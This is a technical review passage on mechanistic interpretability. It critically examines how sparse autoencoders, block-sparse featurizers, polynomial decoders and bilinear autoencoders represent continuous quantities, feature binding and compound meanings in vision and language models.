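A dictionary can represent the quarter circle with two shared atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their latents are 1 and 0 for narrow eye spacing, 0.71 and 0.71 for medium spacing, and 0 and 1 for wide spacing. The reconstruction is exact at every spacing.

It can also tile the curve with atoms that each cover a small stretch. With atoms at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° along the circle and only the nearest one active, the error is largest halfway between two atoms, where the latent is 0.97 and the squared error is 0.07. Adding more atoms reduces the error.

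Training can favour tiling for the same reason that it can favour a latent for "red square". Representing a medium spacing with the two shared atoms takes a total activity of 1.41, while a single atom pointing in the direction of that spacing takes only 1. A strict limit on the number of active latents also favours tiling.

The two solutions mislead in different ways. With shared atoms, neither latent stands for a particular spacing. A researcher might label the first latent "narrow-set eyes", although its value is still 0.71 for medium-set eyes. Raising the second latent to 1 while leaving the first at 1 gives (1, 1), which is off the curve and corresponds to no spacing.

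With tiling, the labels "narrow" and "fairly narrow" can both be accurate, but the list of latents doesn't show that the two are neighbours on one scale. The number of latents also depends on how finely the SAE divides the curve, so ten latents for eye spacing don't necessarily mean the network has ten separate features.

### Continuous quantities in a language model

No published work has tested the face dictionaries above for eye spacing in this way, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows how SAEs represent other continuous quantities in a language model. The paper calls a smooth curve or surface in activation space a manifold. An SAE captures a manifold compactly if one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it, with no more atoms than the dimensions the manifold occupies. The alternative is tiling, which takes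 two forms. In shattering, different regions of the manifold use almost entirely separate latents. In dilution, the sets of latents overlap, but no compact group covers the whole manifold.

The first SAEs were trained on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. They captured the shapes most compactly at an intermediate level of sparsity. Allowing too many active latents diluted the representation.

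They then trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how the dictionaries represented temperatures, ages, years, days, colours and other quantities. For each quantity, they reconstructed the activations from a limited number of latents. Reconstruction kept improving as that number rose well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which is the sign of dilution. For years, some latents followed the last digit and so were active once a decade, while others carried information about the decade.

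*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the researchers' company, Goodfire, uses temperature as an example. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at the cold end of the scale, and another, for extreme heat, was active at the hot end. A reader could not tell from either label that the model represents temperature as a continuum.

The model does seem to use the continuum. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along these manifolds, the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. They also found that the latents of different SAEs matched poorly, although the SAEs gave very similar coordinates to points on the same manifold. This could partly explain why so many latents fail to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE.

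Researchers can try to reassemble a manifold by grouping latents afterwards. Atoms that belong together need not point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents tended to activate together or exclude one another. They recovered known groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call the method a workaround, because latents that serve several purposes make these patterns less clear.

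Bhalla and colleagues argue that a good reconstruction preserves the geometry even when individual latents obscure it. This holds if the reconstruction error is small along the manifold. Most of their SAEs explained about 85 to 88 per cent of the variance, so a reconstruction could still lose a quantity that varies only slightly, as eye spacing might in a face network.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

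Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the dictionary so that its basic unit is a block of several directions. In their block-sparse featurizers, the reconstruction is

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

where each z is now a short vector and each D is a set of directions. One version keeps the blocks whose vectors are longest and sets the others to zero. The length of a vector indicates how strongly a concept is present, and its position within the block indicates which variety of the concept it is. For the curved eye-spacing code, one block with two directions would be enough. Its vector would have a length of 1 at every spacing, and its angle would give the spacing. The numbers within a block can be negative, so a block can also cover a full circle.

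On artificial data built from known manifolds, the three versions of the method recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for an SAE. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in a blog post about the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that a single block did better even when the SAE could use its best several atoms. The test still favours blocks, because the data followed the structure they assume.

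The correct decomposition of real activations is unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe them. Part of the saving from grouping latents into blocks comes from having fewer active units to list. Specifying which 8 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 64 bits, while specifying which 24 of 3,000 separate latents are active takes about 198. A full comparison also has to count the bits for the active units' values, the remaining error and the dictionary. On DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block. Even when the researchers allowed 16, the average block used only about three.

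Their clearest example of a continuous quantity is the direction of a curve. Earlier researchers had found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each detect curves at particular angles, and SAE latents that detect the angles in between. A single block covered all the angles, and three patterns, repeating every 360°, 180° and 120°, accounted for 89 per cent of its variance. The seemingly separate detectors reflected, at least in part, one continuous representation.

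Blocks also describe parts differently. In one picture of a rabbit, an SAE had separate latents for the ears and the face, while a block for the face gave the eyes and nose different positions within the block. This connects a part to the kind of whole it belongs to, but it doesn't show whether changing the nose alters the representation of the eyes, or whether the block encodes the distance between the eyes and nose.

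Later work has extended the method but has not tested facial distances. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) again finds many SAE latents tiling a single helix, in models that control robots. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects to guide how directions form groups, and one of its groups responds to baseball gloves.

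Fel and colleagues describe any such dictionary as a hypothesis about how a network arranges its representations. SAEs assume separate directions, so they tend to cut a curve into pieces. Blocks assume small flat subspaces, so they could combine two features into one unit merely because they occur together. Fel and colleagues expect blocks to work poorly for language and video.

One of their experiments could be adapted to test eye spacing. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving the light around them, and found one block that varied with the amount of light and another that varied with the amount of shadow, whatever the object. An experimenter could render faces in which only the positions of the eyes change, moving each eye separately. Comparing the contrasts of the activations and their reconstructions, as in the composite test, would show whether the code for spacing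 is curved and whether the dictionary preserves the curve. The experimenter should move the eyes after the usual alignment of the face, because alignment can rescale the face and turn a difference in eye spacing into a difference somewhere else.

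## Which colour belongs to which shape: binding in image transformers

The spacing between two eyes is a relation within one object. When a picture contains several objects, a network must also represent which features belong to the same object. This is called the binding problem. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this binding information image transformers keep and what kind of calculation is needed to read it.

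### Information about features and about objects

Huang and colleagues describe a scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code F records which features appear anywhere in the scene. The object code O records which combinations of features appear as objects. With two colours and two shapes, each list has four entries:

| Scene | F: red, blue, square, circle | O: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
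|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Red circle and blue square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

A list of objects determines which features are present, but the reverse is not true. Both of these scenes have the same F.

Let Z be the network's representation of the scene. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at Z, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. The information that Z carries about the objects is the difference:

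I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Part of this is only information about which features are present. Subtracting that part leaves the conditional binding information:

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

If the two scenes in the table are equally likely and no others can occur, F is certain in advance and there is one bit of binding information. A network that only adds colour and shape vectors provides none of it, as with the apple and the pear.

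Binding is also configural. Suppose the item on the left can be red or blue and square or round, and the item on the right always has the other colour and the other shape. The scene then contains a red square only when the left item is red and square or blue and round, which gives the same non-additive pattern, 1, 0, 0 and 1, as in the fruit scenes.

### Eighteen objects in one picture

The main test used ColorShape, a set of pictures of coloured shapes with 8 possible colours and 8 possible shapes, so O has 64 entries. For each picture, Huang and colleagues chose 6 colours and 6 shapes at random. They then picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations, making sure that every chosen colour and shape appeared, and scattered the 18 objects without overlap. Each chosen colour and shape appears three times on average, so someone who knew all the colours and shapes in a picture would still face about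 8 billion possible sets of objects, or 32.9 bits of uncertainty.

They trained probes on the class token of DINOv2-Large, which they call the summary token. For each of the 64 possible objects, a probe received the token and the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list, then estimated the probability that the object was present. The earlier answers help because every picture has exactly 18 objects. They compared linear probes with quadratic probes, which also use products of pairs of inputs, and with deep networks of four 1,024-unit layers. The final test used pictures with selections of colours and shapes that never occurred in training.

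| What the probe reads | Information about objects (bits) | Beyond features (bits) | Share of the possible binding information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear probe | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic probe | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens, attention probe | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |
| Maximum | 39.9 | 32.9 | 100% |

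The first two rows would differ much less in raw accuracy. The linear probe was right about 82 per cent of the time and the quadratic probe about 90 per cent. But always answering "absent" is right 72 per cent of the time, and someone who knew only the features and kept count of the earlier objects could reach about 77 per cent.

The figure of 0.8 per cent probably understates how much a linear probe can read. Huang and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe could read, but a linear probe reads only 2.6 bits about the features. Subtracting 2.6 bits instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9 per cent, which is still only a quarter of what the quadratic probe recovers.

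The quadratic probe's ability to multiply the earlier answers together, an advantage unrelated to the network, doesn't explain the gap between the probes. When Huang and colleagues withheld those answers, the quadratic probe still extracted 12.6 bits about the objects, while the linear probe extracted 5.7 bits even when given them.

The deep network did only slightly better than the quadratic probe, so most of the binding information recovered from the token so far seems to be in products of pairs. A better probe might find more.

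### How a product can encode a red square

Huang and colleagues then tested a more specific form of the quadratic probe, in which the score for a red square is

(U_red x) · (V_square x) + b

Here x is the probe's input and b is a constant. The probes for all red objects share the matrix U_red, and those for all squares share V_square. This version had a sixth of the parameters and left only 2.4 bits more uncertainty. The token therefore seems to contain something about red and something about squares that together indicate a red square when they match.

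A list of places would work this way, although Huang and colleagues don't propose it. Suppose one part of the token records where there is something red, and another part records where there is something square. With only two places, left and right, the four possible scenes look like this:

| Left item, right item | Red on left, red on right | Square on left, square on right | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
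| Red square, blue circle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle, red square | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Blue square, red circle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The dot product is 1 exactly when there is a red square. No weighted sum of the four numbers can distinguish the scenes with a red square from those without one. The first two rows add up to 1, 1, 1, 1, and so do the last two, so any weighted sum has the same total over the first two scenes as over the last two. It therefore can't be above a threshold in both of the first two scenes and below it in both of the others.

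### What this means for a dictionary

An SAE latent is a thresholded weighted sum, so a single latent has the same limitation as a linear probe. In the example, no single latent can detect a red square wherever it appears, but two together can. One is active when "red on left" plus "square on left" exceeds 1, and the other when "red on right" plus "square on right" exceeds 1. Huang and colleagues did not train an SAE, so this is an inference from the form of an SAE.

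Covering every case would take many such latents, because there are 64 combinations for each place. A picture with 18 objects would need at least 18 of these latents to be active at once.

The SAE could instead learn one latent for each of the four numbers. The reconstruction would then be exact, and a later layer could still calculate the dot product from it, but no latent would stand for a red square. Someone reading the active latents could infer the binding only by noticing that two of them refer to the same place. In a real network, what the latents share might not be a place or anything else with an obvious name.

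Two experiments would show which of these happens. The quadratic probe, run on the SAE's reconstruction, would measure how many of the 12.5 bits remain. A linear probe trained on the latents would test whether the SAE's thresholds have made the bindings readable by a weighted sum.

The second experiment would need a dictionary with random directions for comparison, because a large SAE might pass the test only because it has many nonlinear features. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains that with enough random nonlinear features, a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input.

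### Separate tokens keep objects apart

The last probe in the results table uses the spatial tokens, one for each image patch. For every possible object, it learns a query, scores each patch against it, and averages the patches, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It then applies a quadratic function to this average. When the object was in the picture, the highest-scoring patch was almost always on it.

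DINOv2 represents which colour goes with which shape, but much of this information doesn't reach the summary token in a form that the probes could read. The good result for patches is less surprising because the objects in these pictures never overlap. A patch on a red square may only need to represent "red" and "square", since its location already separates it from the other objects. A dictionary for patches could then show the binding by having its "red" and "square" latents active on the same patch. It is unknown whether it would, and the 94.1 per cent result doesn't settle this because the final reading was quadratic.

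Binding gets harder when objects hide one another. In computer-rendered scenes of solid objects, Huang and colleagues raised the camera in steps so that the objects overlapped less. They combined DINOv2-Large's summary token with the average of its patches, and the share of binding information they recovered from this representation rose from 45.0 to 58.7 per cent. On photographs, the same kind of representation gave 40 to 47 per cent across three models.

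All these figures describe the result of binding, not its mechanism. The picture contains all the binding information, and Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can add to it, so a layer can only preserve the information, lose it or change its form. Their measure also needs a list of discrete features fixed in advance, so applying it to eye spacing would require dividing the distances into categories.

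### Scenes with fewer objects

Linear reading works much better in simple scenes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings to predict the colour of a particular object, such as the cube. With two objects per scene and eight possible colours, the probes were 96 per cent accurate. As a control, they trained encoders to represent colours and shapes without linking them, and probes on those embeddings were only 66 per cent accurate. When they varied the number of objects, accuracy fell from about 90 per cent with two to about 60 per cent with many.

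A weighted sum can't recover these pairings from separate colour and shape vectors, so CLIP must have combined colour with shape before the final embedding. A dictionary could therefore plausibly find latents for particular coloured shapes in scenes with two objects. The result may differ from DINOv2's because of the number of objects, but the models and the tests also differed.

CLIP makes little use of this information when it matches pictures to captions. Given a caption with the right colours and one with the colours swapped, it chose correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text embeddings by a single learned matrix, accuracy rose to 95 per cent. Huang and colleagues warn more generally that a network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from it.

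Kutluozen and colleagues found a similar decline with drawings of smiley faces. When a picture contained one face, a linear probe on DINOv3 recovered all nine geometric properties, including eye spacing, with correlations of at least 0.98. With two faces, the probe explained less than about 45 per cent of the variance in any property. It had to predict the properties of the left and right faces separately, and the faces could be anywhere in the picture. Working out which face is further left is itself a non-additive comparison, so a failure to bind attributes to faces may not fully explain the decline.

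### Patches of the same object

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) studied whether networks represent which patches belong to the same object. In DINOv2-Large, a probe that multiplies the activations of two patches judged whether they belonged to the same object with 90.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". A probe that adds one score for each patch did much worse, and they concluded that the network represents the relation quadratically.

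That conclusion doesn't follow from this comparison, because no additive probe could answer the question well. Suppose the patches come from two deer, A and B. The correct answers for the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Adding a score for each patch can't produce these answers, even if every patch carries a simple linear label for its deer, which an SAE could represent with a latent. The linear probe's failure on the summary token is more informative, since that probe would have succeeded if the token had a separate direction for each coloured shape.

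Li and colleagues also tested whether the information matters. In layer 18, they took the part of each activation that their probe reads and shuffled it between patches. A standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, even though they retrained the part of the system that draws the outlines. DINO's training loss also rose, but they say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

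### Binding names to facts in language models

Language models provide better causal evidence. In the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the names and countries are on separate tokens. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model links each name to its country with a shared identifier that doesn't depend on the particular name or country. When the researchers swapped the activations of the two countries, the model still matched each country with its original person, so it was not relying on their positions in the text.

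Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for the rule that matches the identifiers. In a model with 13 billion parameters, linear probes could read names, countries, jobs and foods from single tokens. To decide which ones belonged together, the researchers used a product,

aᵀHb

where a and b are the activations of two tokens and H is a matrix. To find H, they first removed the difference between the identifiers, which left the model guessing between the two countries. They then calculated how much a small change to a name token and a small change to a country token would jointly help the model answer, beyond the effect of each change alone. This is the interaction contrast for very small changes.

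If H picks out the identifiers, swapping that part of the activations between two people should also swap the facts the model outputs about them. Feng and colleagues found that it did, and that a matrix calculated from texts about two people also worked for texts about three.

The identifiers may be simple. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that they largely reflect the order in which entities and attributes appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended this to texts that give several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live now. In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, the tokens for these facts formed a grid, with the order of the people along one direction and the order of the relations along the other. Moving a token's activation across the grid changed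 the model's answers as expected, while disturbing the activations along random directions had little effect.

A weighted sum can recover both positions on this grid, so an SAE could have latents for "second person mentioned" and "first relation mentioned". These latents would still not show that Berlin belongs to Jose, because that depends on whether the latents on two tokens match.

The closest evidence from actual dictionaries is in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025). They examined latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which many researchers suspect are artefacts of training, and linked one group of them to context binding. Identifiers should be active often, since every mention of a person needs one. Researchers who discard these latents as noise could therefore be discarding binding information.

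## Compound meanings and decoders that multiply features

When a network binds "red" to "square", both features keep their ordinary meanings, but a compound such as "Starbucks" means something that neither of its parts does. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) use the Starbucks example to argue that a dictionary's decoder should multiply latents as well as add them.

### Is "Starbucks" one latent or two?

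An ordinary SAE could represent the name "Starbucks" in two ways. It could have a latent for Starbucks, which would hide any connection with stars or coffee. Or it could activate its "star" and "coffee" latents together, but then the reconstruction would be the same as for any other token on which those latents had the same values. Koromilas and colleagues propose keeping the two latents and letting the decoder add an extra term for their combination.

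The results from their trained dictionaries are less tidy. On the word "Starbucks" in a passage about beer with espresso, their new dictionary had one active latent for "star" and another for "coffee" and "tea". The latent they list for the ordinary SAE responds most to "Apple" and "Google", so it may stand for well-known companies, which would include Starbucks. Both dictionaries allow 64 active latents per token, so one or two labels aren't enough to show how either represents the word.

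### From a sum to products

With dᵢ for the atom of latent i, the standard decoder is

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but gives the decoder a direction for every pair and every triple of latents:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼeᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

The direction eᵢⱼ contributes only when latents i and j are both active. Unlike an ordinary SAE, PolySAE can therefore reconstruct an interaction without a conjunction latent, even if each latent depends on a single part. The learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ weight the second- and third-order terms, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

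Learning a separate direction for every pair is impractical. GPT-2 small has activation vectors of 768 numbers, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs. Their directions would take 103 billion numbers, about 800 times as many as the model itself has. PolySAE avoids this with a low-rank factorisation, which derives all the pair directions from a few small matrices. It first compresses the latents into a shorter vector, p = Uᵀz, and then computes

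x̂ = b + C₁p + λ₂C₂p² + λ₃C₃p³

For GPT-2 small, p has 768 numbers, and p² and p³ contain the squares and cubes of only the first 64. The learned matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ turn the results into directions in activation space.

The products appear because squaring a sum creates them. Suppose there are only two latents, "star" and "coffee", and p is the single number 0.6 × star + 0.8 × coffee:

| Star, coffee | p | p² |
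|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | 0.96 |

The contrast of 0.96 is the cross term of the square, 2 × 0.6 × 0.8. The decoder multiplies it by λ₂ and by the single column of C₂ in this example to give the extra contribution for "star" with "coffee". The factorised decoder adds about 690,000 parameters to an SAE of 25 million, or just under 3 per cent.

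This compact design limits what the products can express. All the second-order terms for GPT-2 small must be combinations of the same 64 directions, the columns of C₂. In all four models the researchers tested, p also has as many entries as the activation vector, so p can normally be recovered from C₁p, the additive part of the reconstruction. The product terms are then a fixed function of that additive part, so two different sets of latents with the same weighted sum must receive the same interaction terms.

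The products also cannot distinguish the coffee company from text that happens to mention both stars and coffee. If all the latents have the same values on two tokens, PolySAE reconstructs both tokens identically, as an ordinary SAE does. Its advantage would instead be that it could describe rare compounds without adding a latent for each one, while keeping their parts visible.

### Tests on four language models

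Koromilas and colleagues trained ordinary and polynomial versions of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more than others. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries, so its first latents must give a usable reconstruction on their own.

They compared the dictionaries on six sets of classification tasks, such as telling languages, news topics or professions apart. For each task, they chose the latent whose average value differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on that latent alone. The F1 score combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. These are averages over the three types of SAE:

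| Model | F1, ordinary SAE | F1, PolySAE | Squared error, ordinary SAE | Squared error, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 1.62 | 1.66 |

The average gain is about 8 percentage points, but it shrinks from 12 points in the smallest model to 3 in the largest. Reconstruction error rose in seven of the twelve comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in two. Substituting the reconstructions into the language models preserved their predictions about equally well.

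The probing gain is harder to interpret because the probe does not use the decoder. The classifier takes a latent as input, and the encoder computes latents the same way in both kinds of dictionary, so the products can only have helped by changing which latents the encoder learned. The researchers suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, which leaves each latent with a more focused meaning.

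That is plausible, but PolySAE also changes the additive part of the decoder, by splitting it into the matrices U and C₁ and keeping the columns of U orthogonal. In the ablations on GPT-2 small, a polynomial decoder with neither the low-rank restriction nor orthogonality scored 76.0. Adding the low-rank restriction gave 75.0, and adding orthogonality gave 77.9. The comparable ordinary SAE scored 67.1, so orthogonality explains little of the gain. No ablation removes only the products, so the new parameterisation of the additive part could be responsible.

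PolySAE's advantage also shrinks when the classifier can use five latents instead of one. The average gap, calculated from the paper's figures, falls from 8.3 to 5.5 points. For the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small it falls from 10.8 to 2.4, and on Gemma the ordinary TopK SAE overtakes PolySAE and leads by 7 points. In these cases the ordinary dictionary had much of the information but spread it over more latents.

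Probing scores are a loose measure of a dictionary's quality, because a dictionary can evidently score well without having found the network's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the latents' directions or their patterns of activity were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.69 on sparse probing and the fully trained ones 0.72. PolySAE's gain is larger than that difference, though the two papers' tests may not be directly comparable.

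### Do the products stand for compounds?

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the product terms merely reflect which latents often occur together. For each pair of latents in GPT-2 small, they measured the interaction strength (the length of eᵢⱼ scaled by λ₂) and counted the tokens on which both latents were active. The two quantities were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.06). In the ordinary SAE, by contrast, the covariance of two latents correlated strongly with how often they occurred together (r = 0.82).

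These correlations compare different kinds of quantity. Covariance is calculated from the same activations as the co-occurrence counts, so it rises almost automatically when two latents are often active together. Interaction strength is calculated from the decoder's weights. Random weights would also have a correlation near zero with co-occurrence, so the figure of 0.06 rules out the explanation that interaction strength merely tracks co-occurrence, but it doesn't support the claim that interaction strength captures compound meanings. It would be fairer to compare PolySAE's interaction strengths with the similarity of the atoms in the ordinary SAE, since both are properties of the weights.

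Many of the examples are appealing. A latent for the ending "-ers" interacts with one for "administration" on the word "administrators", and "Canada" interacts with "oil" in a sentence about the Keystone pipeline. A third-order term joins "-ing", "stock" and "invest" on the name "Investing.com". To see how typical such cases are, the researchers took 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with non-negligible interaction strength and had GPT-4o-mini rate how well example sentences for each pair matched the concept the two latents would form together. About 12 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.9.

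However, both latents were active in these sentences. A sentence that activates "Canada" and "oil" is likely to be about Canadian oil whether or not the decoder has a product term for it. A useful control would be to have the same model rate pairs that co-occur equally often but have negligible interaction strength. If 12 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.9, the ratings would provide no evidence about the products.

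The steering experiment seems at first to provide causal evidence. The researchers chose 27 compounds and wrote 12 prompts for each, such as one about a controversial cross-border pipeline. They added a direction to GPT-2's activations while it generated text and checked how highly the model ranked the target word. PolySAE's directions raised the target's rank in 71 per cent of the 324 cases and lowered it in three. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 compounds. On the pipeline prompt, steering with PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" produced "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline".

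But they added dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of two atoms, without the product direction eᵢⱼ. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE's individual atoms are better suited to steering towards these compounds, which the researchers had drawn from PolySAE's interactions. If anything, it is slight evidence against the need for products, because adding "Canada" to "oil" was enough to steer the model towards a particular pipeline. A direct test would add eᵢⱼ alone, or compare dᵢ + dⱼ with and without it.

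### How much was missing, and does the network multiply?

Equal reconstruction error suggests that low-rank products of latents account for little of what ordinary SAEs leave out. Increasing the number of squared and cubed terms beyond 64 did not reduce the error on GPT-2 small either. The activations may still contain interactions, because the ordinary SAE could have fitted them with conjunction latents.

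Compounds are a minority of tokens, so the error on them could still change a lot even if the average error changes little. One could check this by running a version of the composite test on both dictionaries, with texts in which "star" and "coffee" vary independently. If certain combinations were held out of the training data, the ordinary SAE could not have learned a latent for them, so an advantage for PolySAE would be much better evidence that the products capture composition.

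Even a clear win on that test would not show that the network multiplies features. As with the composite faces, a product and a threshold give the same result when each part is either fully present or absent, so a multiplying decoder could fit a network that applies a threshold equally well. The published ablations change the rank of the product terms and the angles between the columns of U, but they don't replace the products with another kind of interaction. If a decoder with thresholds did equally well, the results would no longer favor multiplication.

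The network may not combine the parts of a name like "Starbucks". It might have learned the company as a unit, in the way that people can use the word without thinking of stars. The activation could still resemble "star" plus "coffee" plus a remainder, and PolySAE would describe the remainder as an interaction, which would fit the activation but be wrong about how the network produced it.

Features can also add in one layer and interact in a later one. Ma and colleagues tested this with 16 steering directions from published SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They added 1,024 combinations of the directions and measured the effect on the model's answers to 1,400 exam questions. An additive account of the 16 effects left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained, and including terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39 per cent. The directions were added together, so the interactions must have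 arisen in the computation that followed. A dictionary's decoder can therefore be perfectly additive even when the network's response to a combination of features differs from the sum of their separate effects.

The same experiments give another reason not to rely on reconstruction error. Across six SAEs at one layer of a smaller model, an SAE's reconstruction error on a prompt's activations poorly predicted how closely the combined effect of its latents matched the sum of their separate effects.

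### Separating identity from integration

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) claims more broadly that networks use the same activations to store both which features are present ("identity") and how they combine ("integration"). For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

The first experiment trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second component to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its latents. This component has a linear part and one that multiplies pairs of latents, using nearly the same shortcut as PolySAE. The shortcut squares a weighted sum of the latents, subtracts the square of each term so that no latent interacts with itself, and halves the result. In the "star" and "coffee" example, this gives ½(1.96 − 0.36 − 0.64) = 0.48, which is 0.6 × 0.8.

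The extra component reduced the error by 23.4 per cent, but the linear part supplied 95.5 per cent of the correction and the products only 4.5 per cent. A linear correction from the same latents is not evidence of integration, because it could be added to the SAE's decoder: Dz + Wz = (D + W)z. The baseline was also weak, because Claflin had cut the SAE down to its 250 most active latents. The correction lowered the error from 0.367 to 0.281, but the original SAE's reported error was 0.136, so restoring the missing latents would apparently have helped more.

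Training everything together worked better. The joint system's reconstruction error was 41.3 per cent lower than the SAE's. When its reconstruction replaced the original activations, the resulting distortion of the model's predictions was about half as large (51.6 per cent lower). Most of this again came from the linear part:

| Components added to the SAE | Reduction in distortion of predictions |
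|---|---|
| Linear part only | 50.9% |
| Products only | 8.6% |
| Both | 51.9% |

Claflin emphasises that the products achieved a sixth of the total improvement with 3 per cent of the parameters, but they add only one percentage point once the linear part is in place. The two additional components together make up almost a third of the system's parameters, so part of the improvement over the SAE may come from having more parameters.

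In a separate experiment, Claflin tested for interactions directly, using a design much like the one behind the interaction contrast. The texts were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. Claflin trained another SAE on the internal vectors of the multiplying part, picked the latent that responded most strongly to the differences between the four kinds of text, and set it to various values. The effect on the model's choice of words showed an interaction between formality and emotion (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part did not produce an interaction.

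This is the right kind of test, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one latent out of 7,500, in one layer of one model, and the result would not remain significant after correcting for even a few alternative choices of latent or word list. It is unclear what such latents represent, because the examples that activated them most strongly were mostly punctuation and words like "that".

### Products of activations instead of latents

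Bilinear autoencoders put the multiplication in the encoder. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, define a latent as the product of two weighted sums of the activation vector:

zᵢ = (lᵢ · x)(rᵢ · x)

The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of all pairs of numbers in x, instead of x itself. Because −x produces the same table, an activation and its opposite have the same reconstruction target.

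Combining several such latents gives more flexible detectors. For example, x₁² + x₂² equals 1 at every spacing on the curved code for eye spacing, so one latent can cover the whole curve. A combination can also express the rule for a red square, which no SAE latent could: red on the left times square on the left, plus red on the right times square on the right. In principle, a bilinear autoencoder could therefore make the bindings in DINOv2's summary token visible. The published experiments concern language models, so it is unknown whether it would learn to do this.

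Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compared three versions of the bilinear autoencoder on Qwen 3.5, a 0.8-billion-parameter model. In the simplest version, each latent is the square of one weighted sum. In the composite version, each latent is a mixture of a few such squares, and in the third it can be any mixture. The error was highest for the simplest version and lowest for the third. This is partly expected, because each version is more general than the one before.

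Comparing bilinear autoencoders with an SAE requires converting the errors, because a small error in x becomes an error about twice as large in xxᵀ. After this adjustment, Dooms and Gauderis found that their autoencoders had lower reconstruction error than a TopK SAE in most layers. But the SAE could use only 50 latents per token, while the bilinear latents had no strict limit, only a penalty that encouraged them to be selective. When they imposed a strict limit on a bilinear autoencoder, it needed more than 500 active latents to compete with the others. The better reconstruction may therefore come more from a less sparse code than from multiplication.

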